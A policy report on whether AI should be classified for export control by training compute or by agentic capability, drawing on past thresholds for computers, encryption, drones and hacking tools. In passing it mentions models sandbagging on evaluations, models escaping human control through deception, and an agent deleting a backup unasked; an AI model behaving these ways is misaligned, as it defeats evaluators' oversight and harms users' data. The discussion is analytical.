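# Should AI be classified as dual-use by what it can do rather than by how large it is?

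## What dual-use classification is, and what changed when AI systems began to act

A dual-use item is a good, a piece of software or a body of technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Machine tools that cut car parts can also cut missile parts, and the chemistry of pesticides overlaps with that of nerve agents. Most governments allow trade in such items but require exporters to get a licence for the versions that worry them. Dual-use classification means deciding which versions need one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) uses a typical definition, which includes anything that could serve to design, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Under this law, emailing controlled technology to someone abroad or describing it to them over the telephone can count as an export.

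AI models came under dual-use rules late, and the first rules classified them by scale, meaning the amount of computation used to train a model or its number of parameters. Since then, developers have built AI systems that use software tools, operate computers and work through long tasks. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that cover these "agents" along with models and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Should governments then classify AI by what it can do, especially how well it acts, rather than by how large it is?

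### Control lists, catch-alls and deemed exports

A control list is a government's list of items whose export it licenses or forbids. An entry names the item, usually sets a technical threshold, and carries notes on exemptions. For example, China's commerce ministry has proposed restricting exports of engineering technology for production lines that can each make at least 30,000 tonnes a year of polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar panels. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that solar technology below the thresholds remains free to export. A firm could therefore tell from capacity alone, without working out what the buyer intends, that it would need to apply to export a 30,000-tonne process but not a 20,000-tonne one.

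The United States controls AI chips in the same way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two entries on the US list, 3A090 and 4A090, that define the restricted chips by performance thresholds. The first digit of each code gives the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the kind of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology).

Exporters can usually still export listed items with an authorisation. EU authorities can issue an individual authorisation, which covers one exporter and one end-user, or a global one, which lets one exporter supply a type of item to several end-users or countries. General authorisations let any exporter who meets the conditions export items to certain countries.

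Software and technology are harder to list than machines. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains how the existing tests apply to AI. Software needs a licence if an entry on the control list describes it by technical parameters, or if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technology needs one only if it is "required" to reach the performance that the entry controls. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that in most cases they would not meet the "required" test, even where the finished model would. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are generally exempt, which matters a good deal for open-weight models because anyone can download and run their parameters.

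A catch-all control applies to an item because of what the buyer may do with it. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item once the authorities have told the exporter that it may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Article 5 applies a similar rule to surveillance software that may be used for internal repression. A catch-all needs no technical threshold, which makes it attractive for a technology that changes every few months. Its weakness is that it works only if somebody knows, or at least suspects, what the customer plans to do.

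Under US law, an export can take place inside the United States. Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person in the country counts as a "deemed export" unless that person is a permanent resident, according to *Deemed exports*, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's licensing office. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The rule covers source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a finished program, as Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* shows. If a government lists an AI technology, it can therefore affect who may work on it in a California laboratory as well as who may buy it abroad.

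### Export rules and safety rules

Export classification is separate from domestic safety regulation, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because they share words and numbers. Export law applies when an item crosses a border or reaches a foreign person. A safety law applies to a company that offers a product at home, even if the product is never exported, and typically requires testing, documentation or reports. The EU's AI Act is a safety law. Whether it treats a system as high-risk depends partly on the system's intended use, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it is unsettled whether a provider's own description of that use is enough to keep an agent out of the category.

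*Double-edged tech*, a brief from the Brussels think tank CFG, points out that the EU's AI Act never calls AI models "dual-use", while the 2023 US executive order on AI used the term "dual-use foundation model". The brief ties the order's term to dangerous abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons. But *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that, in practice, the order identified frontier models by their size and compute rather than by assessing what tasks they could do.

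The order attached reporting duties to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used the same threshold in an export entry, 4E091, to decide which closed models' weights needed a licence. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts this episode and the entry's later rescission. Mistakes are more serious under a licensing rule than under a reporting rule, because a harmless model above the threshold may lose its developer a sale rather than just create some paperwork.

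### From a model that answers to a system that acts

A model, in the sense that matters here, is a program that developers create by having it learn from data rather than by writing out its rules. What it has learned sits in its weights, also known as parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The parameter count is simply how many there are. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into setting them, which engineers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations. For language models a common rule of thumb connects the two:

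training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of the American threshold. Training a model with half as many parameters on twice as much text takes the same compute, so parameter count and training compute can rank models differently.

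People usually use an AI model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and filters. The part of a system that lets a model act is called the scaffold. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, divides the scaffold into a fixed text that frames the task, code that finds tool requests in the model's output and carries them out, and code that extracts the final answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt over several uncertain steps and interact with its environment, "with little to no human oversight".

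A small company runs its website on a server with outdated software, and an employee has the routine job of updating it without losing customer data.

With a chatbot, the employee asks a question and gets back written steps: find out which version is running, copy the database somewhere safe, install the new version, restart, and check that the site loads. The employee then types the commands. If the backup fails because the disk is full, the employee reads the error, perhaps asks the chatbot about it, and chooses which files to delete. A person with the password carries out every step and can stop at any point.

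With an agent, the employee writes one instruction and gives the system an account on the server. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model outputs a command in a set format, and the scaffold runs it on the server, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until an output marks the job as finished, perhaps forty commands later. If the disk fills up, the error message goes to the model rather than to the employee. The next command may delete old log files or, in a worse case, last week's backup, and the employee may learn of the deletion from a summary.

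The advice in the two cases could be identical, but the agent also has tools, which turn text into changes on a machine. The loop matters at least as much, because it feeds errors back to the agent, which can then try again after a wrong command. Permissions limit how far the effects reach. An account that can only install updates can do less damage than one with full control, so Bengio and colleagues put "least privilege" (giving an agent no more access than its task needs) first among their ten principles for managing agents. With an agent, a person also makes one decision at the start instead of one for each command.

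Some of the skill this work requires carries over to military and criminal intrusion. An intruder also finds out which version a server runs, gets an account, issues commands and works around errors.

A chatbot and an agent may contain the same weights, which makes classification difficult. The *SIA* researchers built their agent around gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. An exporter could likewise sell a model without tools, and the buyer could write the scaffold afterwards. Tests of the bare model would not settle what the buyer could then do with it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions are a poor guide to how an agent built on it will behave, because the inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing all differ. The paper concerns safe behaviour more than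 ability, and it acknowledges that its evidence is preliminary. But Bengio and colleagues similarly note that evaluation results in general may depend substantially on the tools, memory and setup. Results also depend on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to bring out a model's full ability. Any rule about action therefore has to specify whether the evaluator tests the weights or the whole system, and with which tools.

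### Three possible answers

A scale test classifies a model as dual-use once its training compute or parameter count passes a set figure. An action test would do so once the model's measured action-taking capability passes a set level. Action-taking capability is how well a system plans and completes tasks using tools or computers with little human help. One answer is that the action test should replace the scale test, because compute was only ever a stand-in for what a model can do, and governments should measure capability directly if they can.

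Another answer is to use both size and capability, which can mean two different rules. If meeting either test is enough, the list grows to include small but capable agents as well as huge models that nobody has yet connected to tools. If an item has to meet both, the list shrinks, and officials can use compute as a first filter to decide which models should go through the more expensive capability test.

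A third view rejects both size and general capability as criteria, because neither is a weapon, and an agent that books flights might score as well on a general test as one that breaks into servers. On this view, states should write control-list entries that each cover one dangerous function, such as finding software vulnerabilities, or should control end uses through catch-alls. EU law already defines cyber-surveillance items by function, as items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, with no reference to size. SIPRI's Brockmann suggests both new entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition and clearer positions from states on which end uses of AI should trigger controls. This approach is difficult because a general-purpose model is not specially designed for anything in particular, and because officials have to think of a function before they can list it.

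### Five criteria for a test

The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), through which 42 countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, has published its criteria for choosing which dual-use items to list. An item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members also consider whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, whether countries outside the group can supply it, and whether another regime already controls it. This report compares the tests for AI using five criteria, largely adapted from these.

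A good threshold separates items that would add to someone's ability to do serious harm from items that would not. A threshold can fail by missing a dangerous item or by catching a safe one, and the two kinds of failure need to be counted separately.

Before export, an exporter or an official can check the capacity of a polysilicon line in engineering records, and a developer can add up training compute from its own logs. But an agent's ability can be measured only through trials, and two competent evaluators may get different results. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

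Fixed thresholds become outdated as technology advances, so members of the Wassenaar Arrangement revise their lists, most recently at their 2025 plenary. Thresholds based on scale have a particular problem because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements have increasingly come from further training after the main run and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A threshold based on the actions a system can take would also need revision, since agents that are exceptional one year may be ordinary the next.

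A developer might evade the test by stopping training just short of a compute limit, or by releasing a model's weights without the scaffold that made it score highly. Models may also do worse on a test than they could, a behaviour known as sandbagging, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a current problem for evaluators. Foreign availability matters too, because no one needs to evade the test if buyers can download an equivalent model from another country.

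Finally, an action test could restrict harmless trade. Brockmann warns that export controls cannot cover all transfers of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and commerce. The warning is especially relevant to this test because many ordinary companies want to buy agents that can update a server unattended.

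## How older control lists drew the line for computers, encryption, drones and hacking tools

Governments set thresholds for dual-use technology long before AI models existed, and the older entries on their control lists show how well different kinds of threshold work over time. For computers, officials used a measure of speed, the nearest older equivalent of training compute. For encryption, they combined a numerical threshold with a broad exemption for consumer products. Some entries for underwater vehicles and drones depend on whether the machine can steer itself, and those for hacking tools depend on what the tool is for.

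Most of these entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which in 1996 replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a report for the US Congress, explains that Wassenaar members, unlike CoCom members, cannot block one another's exports. Each government decides on its own licences, so one member may sell what another has just refused to. Members copy each year's changes to the shared lists into national law. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) gives the current wording for all four technologies.

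### Computers: a limit that ordinary machines kept passing

In 1992 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer faster than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson trace this threshold up to 2002. Later thresholds use a different unit, the weighted teraflop (WT).

| From | US licence threshold | Destinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | General |
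| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | General |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for any buyer | Countries such as China, Russia, India and Pakistan |
| Early 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones | The same |
| Late 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | The same |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | The same |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | The same |
| 2006 | 0.75 WT | The same |
| 2023 | 70 WT, up from 29 | The same |

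The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, or about one doubling a year. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so all of them would have exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers in China.

Each increase freed many computers from licensing. Officials issued 395 computer export licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls*, a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In a later review, GAO found that only 141 of the 4,092 high-performance computers the government had approved for export to sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999 had needed a licence.

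The evidence for a new limit was sometimes thin. The Bush administration justified the 2002 increase partly by predicting that systems with 32 Intel Itanium processors would soon be widely available, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*, a trade-press report. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis. Two decades later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) gave a similar reason for raising the limit from 29 to 70 WT. Servers with 32 processor sockets, which banks and hospitals wanted for their databases, were about to pass the old limit. Wassenaar members thought 70 WT would leave room for "a few years' growth". The Bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications, since the new limit only kept pace with the hardware.

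Raising the threshold was not enough, because the unit, MTOPS, was flawed. It measured raw speed, not how well a machine ran any particular application, as GAO noted in 1998. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the MTOPS formula rated clusters of cheap, widely sold processors as equal to specialised supercomputers with far greater military value. The formula also counted short calculations that multimedia chips did well, which overstated some machines' scientific ability by up to a factor of two.

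The replacement, adjusted peak performance, gives each processor a weight:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the processor's peak rate of 64-bit calculations, in trillions per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which performs one operation on a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other kind. A machine with a hundred processors, each running at 2 billion cycles a second and completing eight calculations per cycle, has a combined peak of 1.6 trillion calculations a second. With ordinary processors it scores 0.48 WT, below the 2006 limit of 0.75, but with vector processors it scores 1.44 WT and needs a licence.

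The weights came from benchmark results and the performance of real applications. US officials had in effect used evidence about capability to correct a measure of size, and the corrected measure separated the two kinds of machine better. But it also became outdated, and Wassenaar members agreed to raise the threshold in 2009, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and in 2011, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). They raised it again at the plenaries of 2013, whose changes the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) put into US law, and 2015, whose changes appear in the Federal Register (2016).

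Buyers could also get around the limit by linking uncontrolled computers into clusters. When the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO found that people had built such clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS. The present formula leaves out processors joined only by a local area network, so a cluster linked that way has no combined score. By 2006, Chinese commodity clusters were among the 500 fastest computers in the world, which was one reason the Bureau gave for not setting the limit lower.

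From 1996 to 2000 the United States also set a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones, so exporters had to know who the buyer really was. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov got 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and a Chinese military research institute got a Sun Microsystems computer through a distributor in Hong Kong. In 2002 US officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of computers already shipped to China.

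A computer's speed was only part of the danger. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion takes secret data from real tests as well as a fast computer. A country without that data gains much less from the computer.

One newer entry on the UK list controls quantum computers by both size and error rate, with size measured in qubits (the basic units of quantum information). A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if its error rate for a standard operation is at most 1 in 10,000. For 200 to 349 qubits, that limit rises to 1 in 500, and at 2,000 qubits a machine needs a licence whatever its error rate. An AI rule could work the same way, controlling small models only if they are highly capable and large models at a lower level of capability. However, it would be difficult to find a measure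 of AI capability as well defined as a qubit's error rate.

### Encryption: a low number and a long list of exemptions

The encryption entry, 5A002, covers products that use a secret key of more than 56 bits to keep data confidential. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, and 56 bits allow about 72 quadrillion. For ciphers with one public and one private key, the limits are 512 bits for systems such as RSA and 112 bits for those based on elliptic curves. The entry covers the newest ciphers, designed to withstand quantum computers, based on the type of mathematical problem they use, with no minimum key length.

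The 56-bit threshold barely separates sensitive products from ordinary ones, because the standard cipher in phones and web browsers uses at least 128 bits. On its own, the threshold would require licences for a vast amount of consumer electronics, so the exemptions determine which products need one. Under the Cryptography Note, a product is exempt if shops or websites sell it to the public without restriction, the user cannot easily change its encryption, and the buyer can install it without much help from the supplier. The seller must also give the authorities technical details if they ask. Officials can consider price, quantity, typical customers and the skill needed to use the product. Other exemptions cover bank transactions, medical records, smart cards and digital signatures.

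This arrangement handles change better than the computer limit did. When strong encryption spreads to a new kind of consumer product, the product can qualify for the exemption without any government amending the number. But the arrangement is complex, with notes and definitions far longer than the entry itself.

Entry 5A004 applies a different test to tools for breaking encryption. It covers systems designed or modified to defeat cryptography and recover passwords, keys or readable text. It sets no key-length threshold, and the mass-market exemption, which eases controls on widely sold encryption products, does not apply to it.

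That distinction matters for AI because one product may do both jobs. A subscription agent sold online at a published price would probably meet the conditions of a mass-market exemption, even if it were very good at breaking into servers. An open-weight model might not meet them, because users can retrain it, but the separate exemption for public-domain material would usually cover it. Wide sale is reasonable evidence that a government can no longer keep a product from its adversaries, but poor evidence that the product is harmless.

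### Drones and underwater vehicles: the precedent for an action test

Several entries in the marine and aerospace categories refer to autonomy or the absence of a human operator, but the meaning of these terms varies between entries.

| Entry | Item | Condition on independence | What else the entry requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8A001.b | Crewed submersible | Can cruise under water without a support vessel | For example, 10 hours of such operation and a range of 25 nautical miles |
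| 8A001.c.1.a | Uncrewed submersible | Designed to decide a course without real-time human assistance | Nothing |
| 8A002.b | Control system for a submersible | Steers the vehicle automatically | For example, holds position within 10 metres of a set point |
| 9A012.a | Drone | Designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's sight | An hour's endurance, or half an hour and the ability to take off in gusts of 46.3 km/h |
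| 9A112.b | Drone | Can fly and navigate autonomously, or under human control beyond direct sight | An aerosol dispenser holding more than 20 litres, or a design that allows for one |

In the first row, "autonomously" describes a vessel with people aboard, not a machine making decisions. The uncrewed submersible is much closer to an AI agent. If it is designed to set its own course relative to any geographical reference, it needs a licence at any size and depth, and the entry is on Wassenaar's list of very sensitive items. A tethered uncrewed vehicle, which has neither this ability nor an acoustic link, is controlled only if it can work below 1,000 metres and meets a further condition on its thrusters or data link. For submersibles, then, governments already use the ability to act without a person in place of a physical threshold.

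The test is easy to apply because it concerns design. An official can read the specification to see whether the vehicle has a navigation system that chooses routes, without having to run trials and set a pass mark. The entry for control systems also sets a performance standard, an accuracy of 10 metres, which an inspector could check in the water.

Entry 9A112.b controls drones that have aerosol equipment and can fly either autonomously or under a remote pilot beyond direct sight. Autonomy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control under this part of the entry. The concern is a machine that could spread a chemical or biological agent over a distance. Another part of the same entry covers any other drone that can fly 300 kilometres, however it is steered. A related entry for aircraft sprayers controls equipment that produces very fine droplets, but exempts systems "demonstrated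 not to be capable" of delivering biological agents as infectious aerosols. An exporter can show this for a sprayer using its droplets and flow rates. Showing that a general AI agent cannot do something is much harder, because the result depends on how well testers elicit its abilities.

The wording for submersibles would also cover far too much if a government copied it into an AI entry. Choosing a course without real-time help is unusual in a vehicle and valuable to a navy, but every AI agent that updates a server or books a flight chooses its own steps this way. An AI entry would also need to specify either a level of performance, like the 10 metres, or a dangerous function, like the spray tank.

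### Hacking tools: the right function, the wrong people

In 2013 Wassenaar members agreed controls relating to "intrusion software", which broadly means code that evades a device's defences to take or alter data, or to make the device run someone else's instructions. The entries cover systems and programs specially designed or modified to generate, command or deliver intrusion software (4A005 and 4D004), and the technology for developing it (4E001.c), but not the intrusion software itself. Members were aiming at companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, and they wrote the entries without any numerical threshold.

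The United States was slow to adopt the 2013 cybersecurity controls. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security put the other 2013 changes into US law but held these back for a separate rule. It published a proposal in May 2015, and security researchers objected strongly. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends the code to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Under the proposal, the researcher might have needed a licence to report the flaw. Companies with international security teams faced the same problem internally because of the rule on deemed exports. The proposal would not have stopped attackers, since they do not apply for licences.

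The Bureau did not bring the proposal into force, and the United States asked the other members for changes. In December 2017 they agreed exemptions that remain in the current text. The technology controls no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure", which means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can fix it. Nor do they apply to "cyber incident response", the exchange of necessary information about an incident with those handling it. A note to 4D004 also exempts software that only provides updates authorised by the system's owner. The Bureau issued its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement, with a licence exception for many legitimate cybersecurity exports.

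The exemptions solve the problem by depending on who receives the item and for what purpose. The same exploit code can be exempt when it goes to the software's maker but need a licence when it goes to a broker. This is sensible, but it removes the main convenience of a control list, which is that officials can classify an item by examining it. The episode also shows that a narrowly worded function can still cover defenders' work. An entry for AI systems that find software vulnerabilities, such as the one in China's draft list, would immediately raise the same difficulty.

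### How existing entries reach AI without naming it

The computer category has an entry for "neural computers", but it defines them as hardware that can change the strength and number of its own connections, so a neural network running as software on ordinary chips falls outside it. An AI model is usually controlled only through its link to another listed item, under the two tests described earlier: "specially designed or modified" for software and "required" for technology.

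Suppose a company trains a model on sonar and current records so that an uncrewed submersible can choose its own route. Entry 8D001 covers software specially designed for such a vehicle, so the model needs a licence. If an engineer at the same company instead asks a general coding model to write the route-finding program, the finished program needs a licence but the coding model does not, even though it wrote most of it and could do the same for another customer.

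The "required" test leads to a similar result. It covers only the portion of a technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. The UK definition adds that different goods may share required technology, so a model is not exempt merely because it has many uses. But someone still has to identify the responsible portion. In a set of engineering drawings, it may be a few pages. A general model's abilities are spread across billions of weights, and nobody can separate the weights responsible for a controlled use, such as steering submarines, from those responsible for ordinary uses, such as writing invoices.

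SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann suggests that exporters look for signs of purpose at each stage of development: the goal, the training data, the choice of learning method and the training itself. Raw data reveals little, but somebody who selects and labels thousands of images of armoured vehicles probably has a use in mind. The approach works fairly well for arms manufacturers, many of whom prepare or commission their own data, but badly for models built for many applications and sold off the shelf, even though these can end up in the same weapons. Some governments also interpret "specially designed" more strictly than others, so two exporters of similar models may get different answers. Brockmann wants states to publish guidance on when a model meets either test.

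Clearer guidance would make the law more predictable, but the law would still not test capability, because both tests look for a connection to a particular listed item. A mediocre model trained for one military task can so need a licence while a far more capable general agent does not. Governments have done little to close this gap by naming AI software directly, apart from the short-lived US control on model weights. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes existing US controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche, closed-weight products, and argues that broader controls would mostly be ineffective.

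### How the four approaches score

The ratings below are judgements, based on the five criteria, of how the entries have worked in practice. The rating for vehicles is based on less history than the one for computers.

| Criterion | Computers | Encryption | Vehicles | Hacking tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates dangerous items from safe ones | Poor | Poor by key length, fair with exemptions | Good | Fair since 2017 |
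| Can be checked before export | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| Stays current | Poor | Good | Fair | Good |
| Resists evasion and foreign supply | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Spares harmless trade | Fair after each increase | Good | Fair | Poor in the 2015 proposal, fair now |

The computer limit did best on predictability and consistency, where an AI action test looks weakest. A manufacturer could calculate a machine's score from its design before building it, and anyone else with the same figures would get the same answer. This helps explain why governments kept a measure they knew was flawed. When US officials looked for alternatives to MTOPS from 1999 onwards, some of the more rigorous ones accounted for memory or connection speed, but the alternatives either raised problems of definition or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data. The AI test would have the same problem,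 because evaluators may need access to a developer's model, tools and safeguards to get a reliable result.

Entries without numerical thresholds can also become outdated. In 2021 Wassenaar members dropped a control, unchanged since 1996, on data about four manufacturing processes because firms were using those processes to make cars and golf clubs. The "fair" rating for vehicles reflects the same risk, since self-steering will be less useful for deciding which submersibles to control once most civilian ones have it.

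Vehicles score best overall, largely because a submersible is a physical object that someone has to build and ship, and customs officers can inspect it. Software has none of these advantages, and Brockmann notes that authorities often need audits and digital forensics to detect its transfer at all. An action test for AI could borrow the wording of the vehicle entries, but authorities would have to enforce it under the conditions that made the encryption and hacking-tool controls so easy to evade.

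## The case for and against classifying AI by scale

The people who wrote the first AI rules chose training compute because it is easy to calculate and check. Speed had appealed to regulators of computers for much the same reason. A US executive order of 2023, a US export control of January 2025 and the EU's AI Act set the pattern. Their drafters were worried about dangerous abilities, but they used the number of operations in training to decide which models to look at.

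### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, usable in a wide range of contexts and containing at least tens of billions of parameters. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in powerful cyber-attacks; and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards against these uses still met the definition.

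The order's definition combined a loose size requirement with a test of dangerous ability. The order left the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, the trigger was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That thousandfold difference shows that the drafters thought the risk per operation varied by field.

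Companies whose models exceeded the compute threshold had to tell the government how they protected the model's weights and how it had performed in safety tests. Until official testing guidance existed, those reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on finding software vulnerabilities, self-replication and "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events". *The LLM Mirage* is right that the order selected models by compute, but the order then required companies to report what those models could do, including what actions they could take.

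President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), before Commerce had put any other test into force. An order Trump signed in June 2026 relies instead on classified tests of cyber ability.

### Entry 4E091, which nobody enforces

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, took effect a week before the revocation. It created entry 4E091, which covers the parameters of any AI model "trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'". Exporting them anywhere requires a licence, which officials presume they will refuse for destinations outside a group of 18 partner countries. Companies based in the partner countries can receive them under an exception if they meet security conditions.

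The entry covers only copies of the weights. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a foreign customer could still run the most capable American model as an agent over the internet. The Bureau mentioned in its introduction that better models increasingly support agents "able to interact with digital and physical systems", but the entry does not use that ability as a criterion.

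The Bureau gave two reasons for choosing 10²⁶. First, government experts expected the next generation of models, trained at about that scale, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. Second, controlling models below that threshold would have been ineffective because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. The second reason would apply no matter how dangerous the smaller models were.

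Models with published weights were exempt, and this exemption could raise the threshold for closed models too. A closed model needed no licence if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take, with the best published methods, to match the most advanced open model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If someone published a model whose scores would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations could be exported without a licence. Officials at the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy could issue opinions on the current threshold. The scale test therefore contained a capability test, which officials would have had to run each time a better open model appeared.

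Exporters were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its enforcement staff not to apply it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated 12 May, found that the rule remains legally in effect until Commerce completes a formal rulemaking, although people often describe it as rescinded. GAO also decided that the non-enforcement policy is a rule, which Commerce must submit to Congress.

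The Bureau had by then tried to replace the framework. The government had planned, according to its official agenda, to rescind parts of the framework and provide a "more streamlined" one. The Bureau sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 26 February 2026, and the office announced on 13 March that the Bureau had withdrawn it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), which could not explain the withdrawal. When GAO issued its decision two months later, the only US export entry for general AI models was still in the regulations, but nobody was enforcing it and nothing had replaced it.

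### The EU's presumption and its list of other criteria

The EU uses a lower compute threshold for a different purpose. Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", as measured by suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Providers of such models have extra duties. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

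For those decisions, the Commission must consider the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*. The list begins with measures of scale (the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the training compute) and continues with the kinds of input and output the model handles. *Recital 111*, which explains the purpose of the designation power, also mentions the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can access. The Commission's guidance on agents states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

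European law therefore already allows something like an action test for models that fall below the compute threshold. The criteria include autonomy but don't specify a required level or a way to measure it, so officials must weigh it against the other criteria. That may suit an authority deciding one case at a time, but it would give little help to an exporter trying to classify its own product.

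LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the systemic-risk criteria among the work to postpone. France and Germany had been pressing for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold by itself, without new legislation, but in April 2026 it had still not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

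Classification has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A summary on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) page describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". That fairly describes the law's aim, but a provider will usually learn that the Act covers its model by adding up the operations used to train it.

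### How to count operations, and why the count can mislead

The technical notes to 4E091 derive the rule of thumb for training compute. In a single network layer with N weights, passing one piece of data forward takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, takes 4N. The total is therefore 6N operations for each piece of data, or 6ND for D pieces. In a language model, each piece of data is a token.

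Many recent models are sparse, which complicates the calculation. A sparse model divides most of its weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. The unused weights do no arithmetic, so the formula needs the number of active parameters:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The dense model below has the dimensions that Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The sparse one is hypothetical.

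| | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 2 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 405 billion | 50 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Rank by total parameters | Second | First |
| Rank by training compute | First | Second |
| Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Above the US 10²⁶ | No | No |

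The sparse model has about five times as many parameters, but the dense one took about four times as much compute to train. A one-trillion-parameter limit would cover only the sparse model, while the EU's presumption covers only the dense one. Neither figure shows which model would be better at breaking into a server. The conflict matters for any government that uses both measures, as China does in its draft list.

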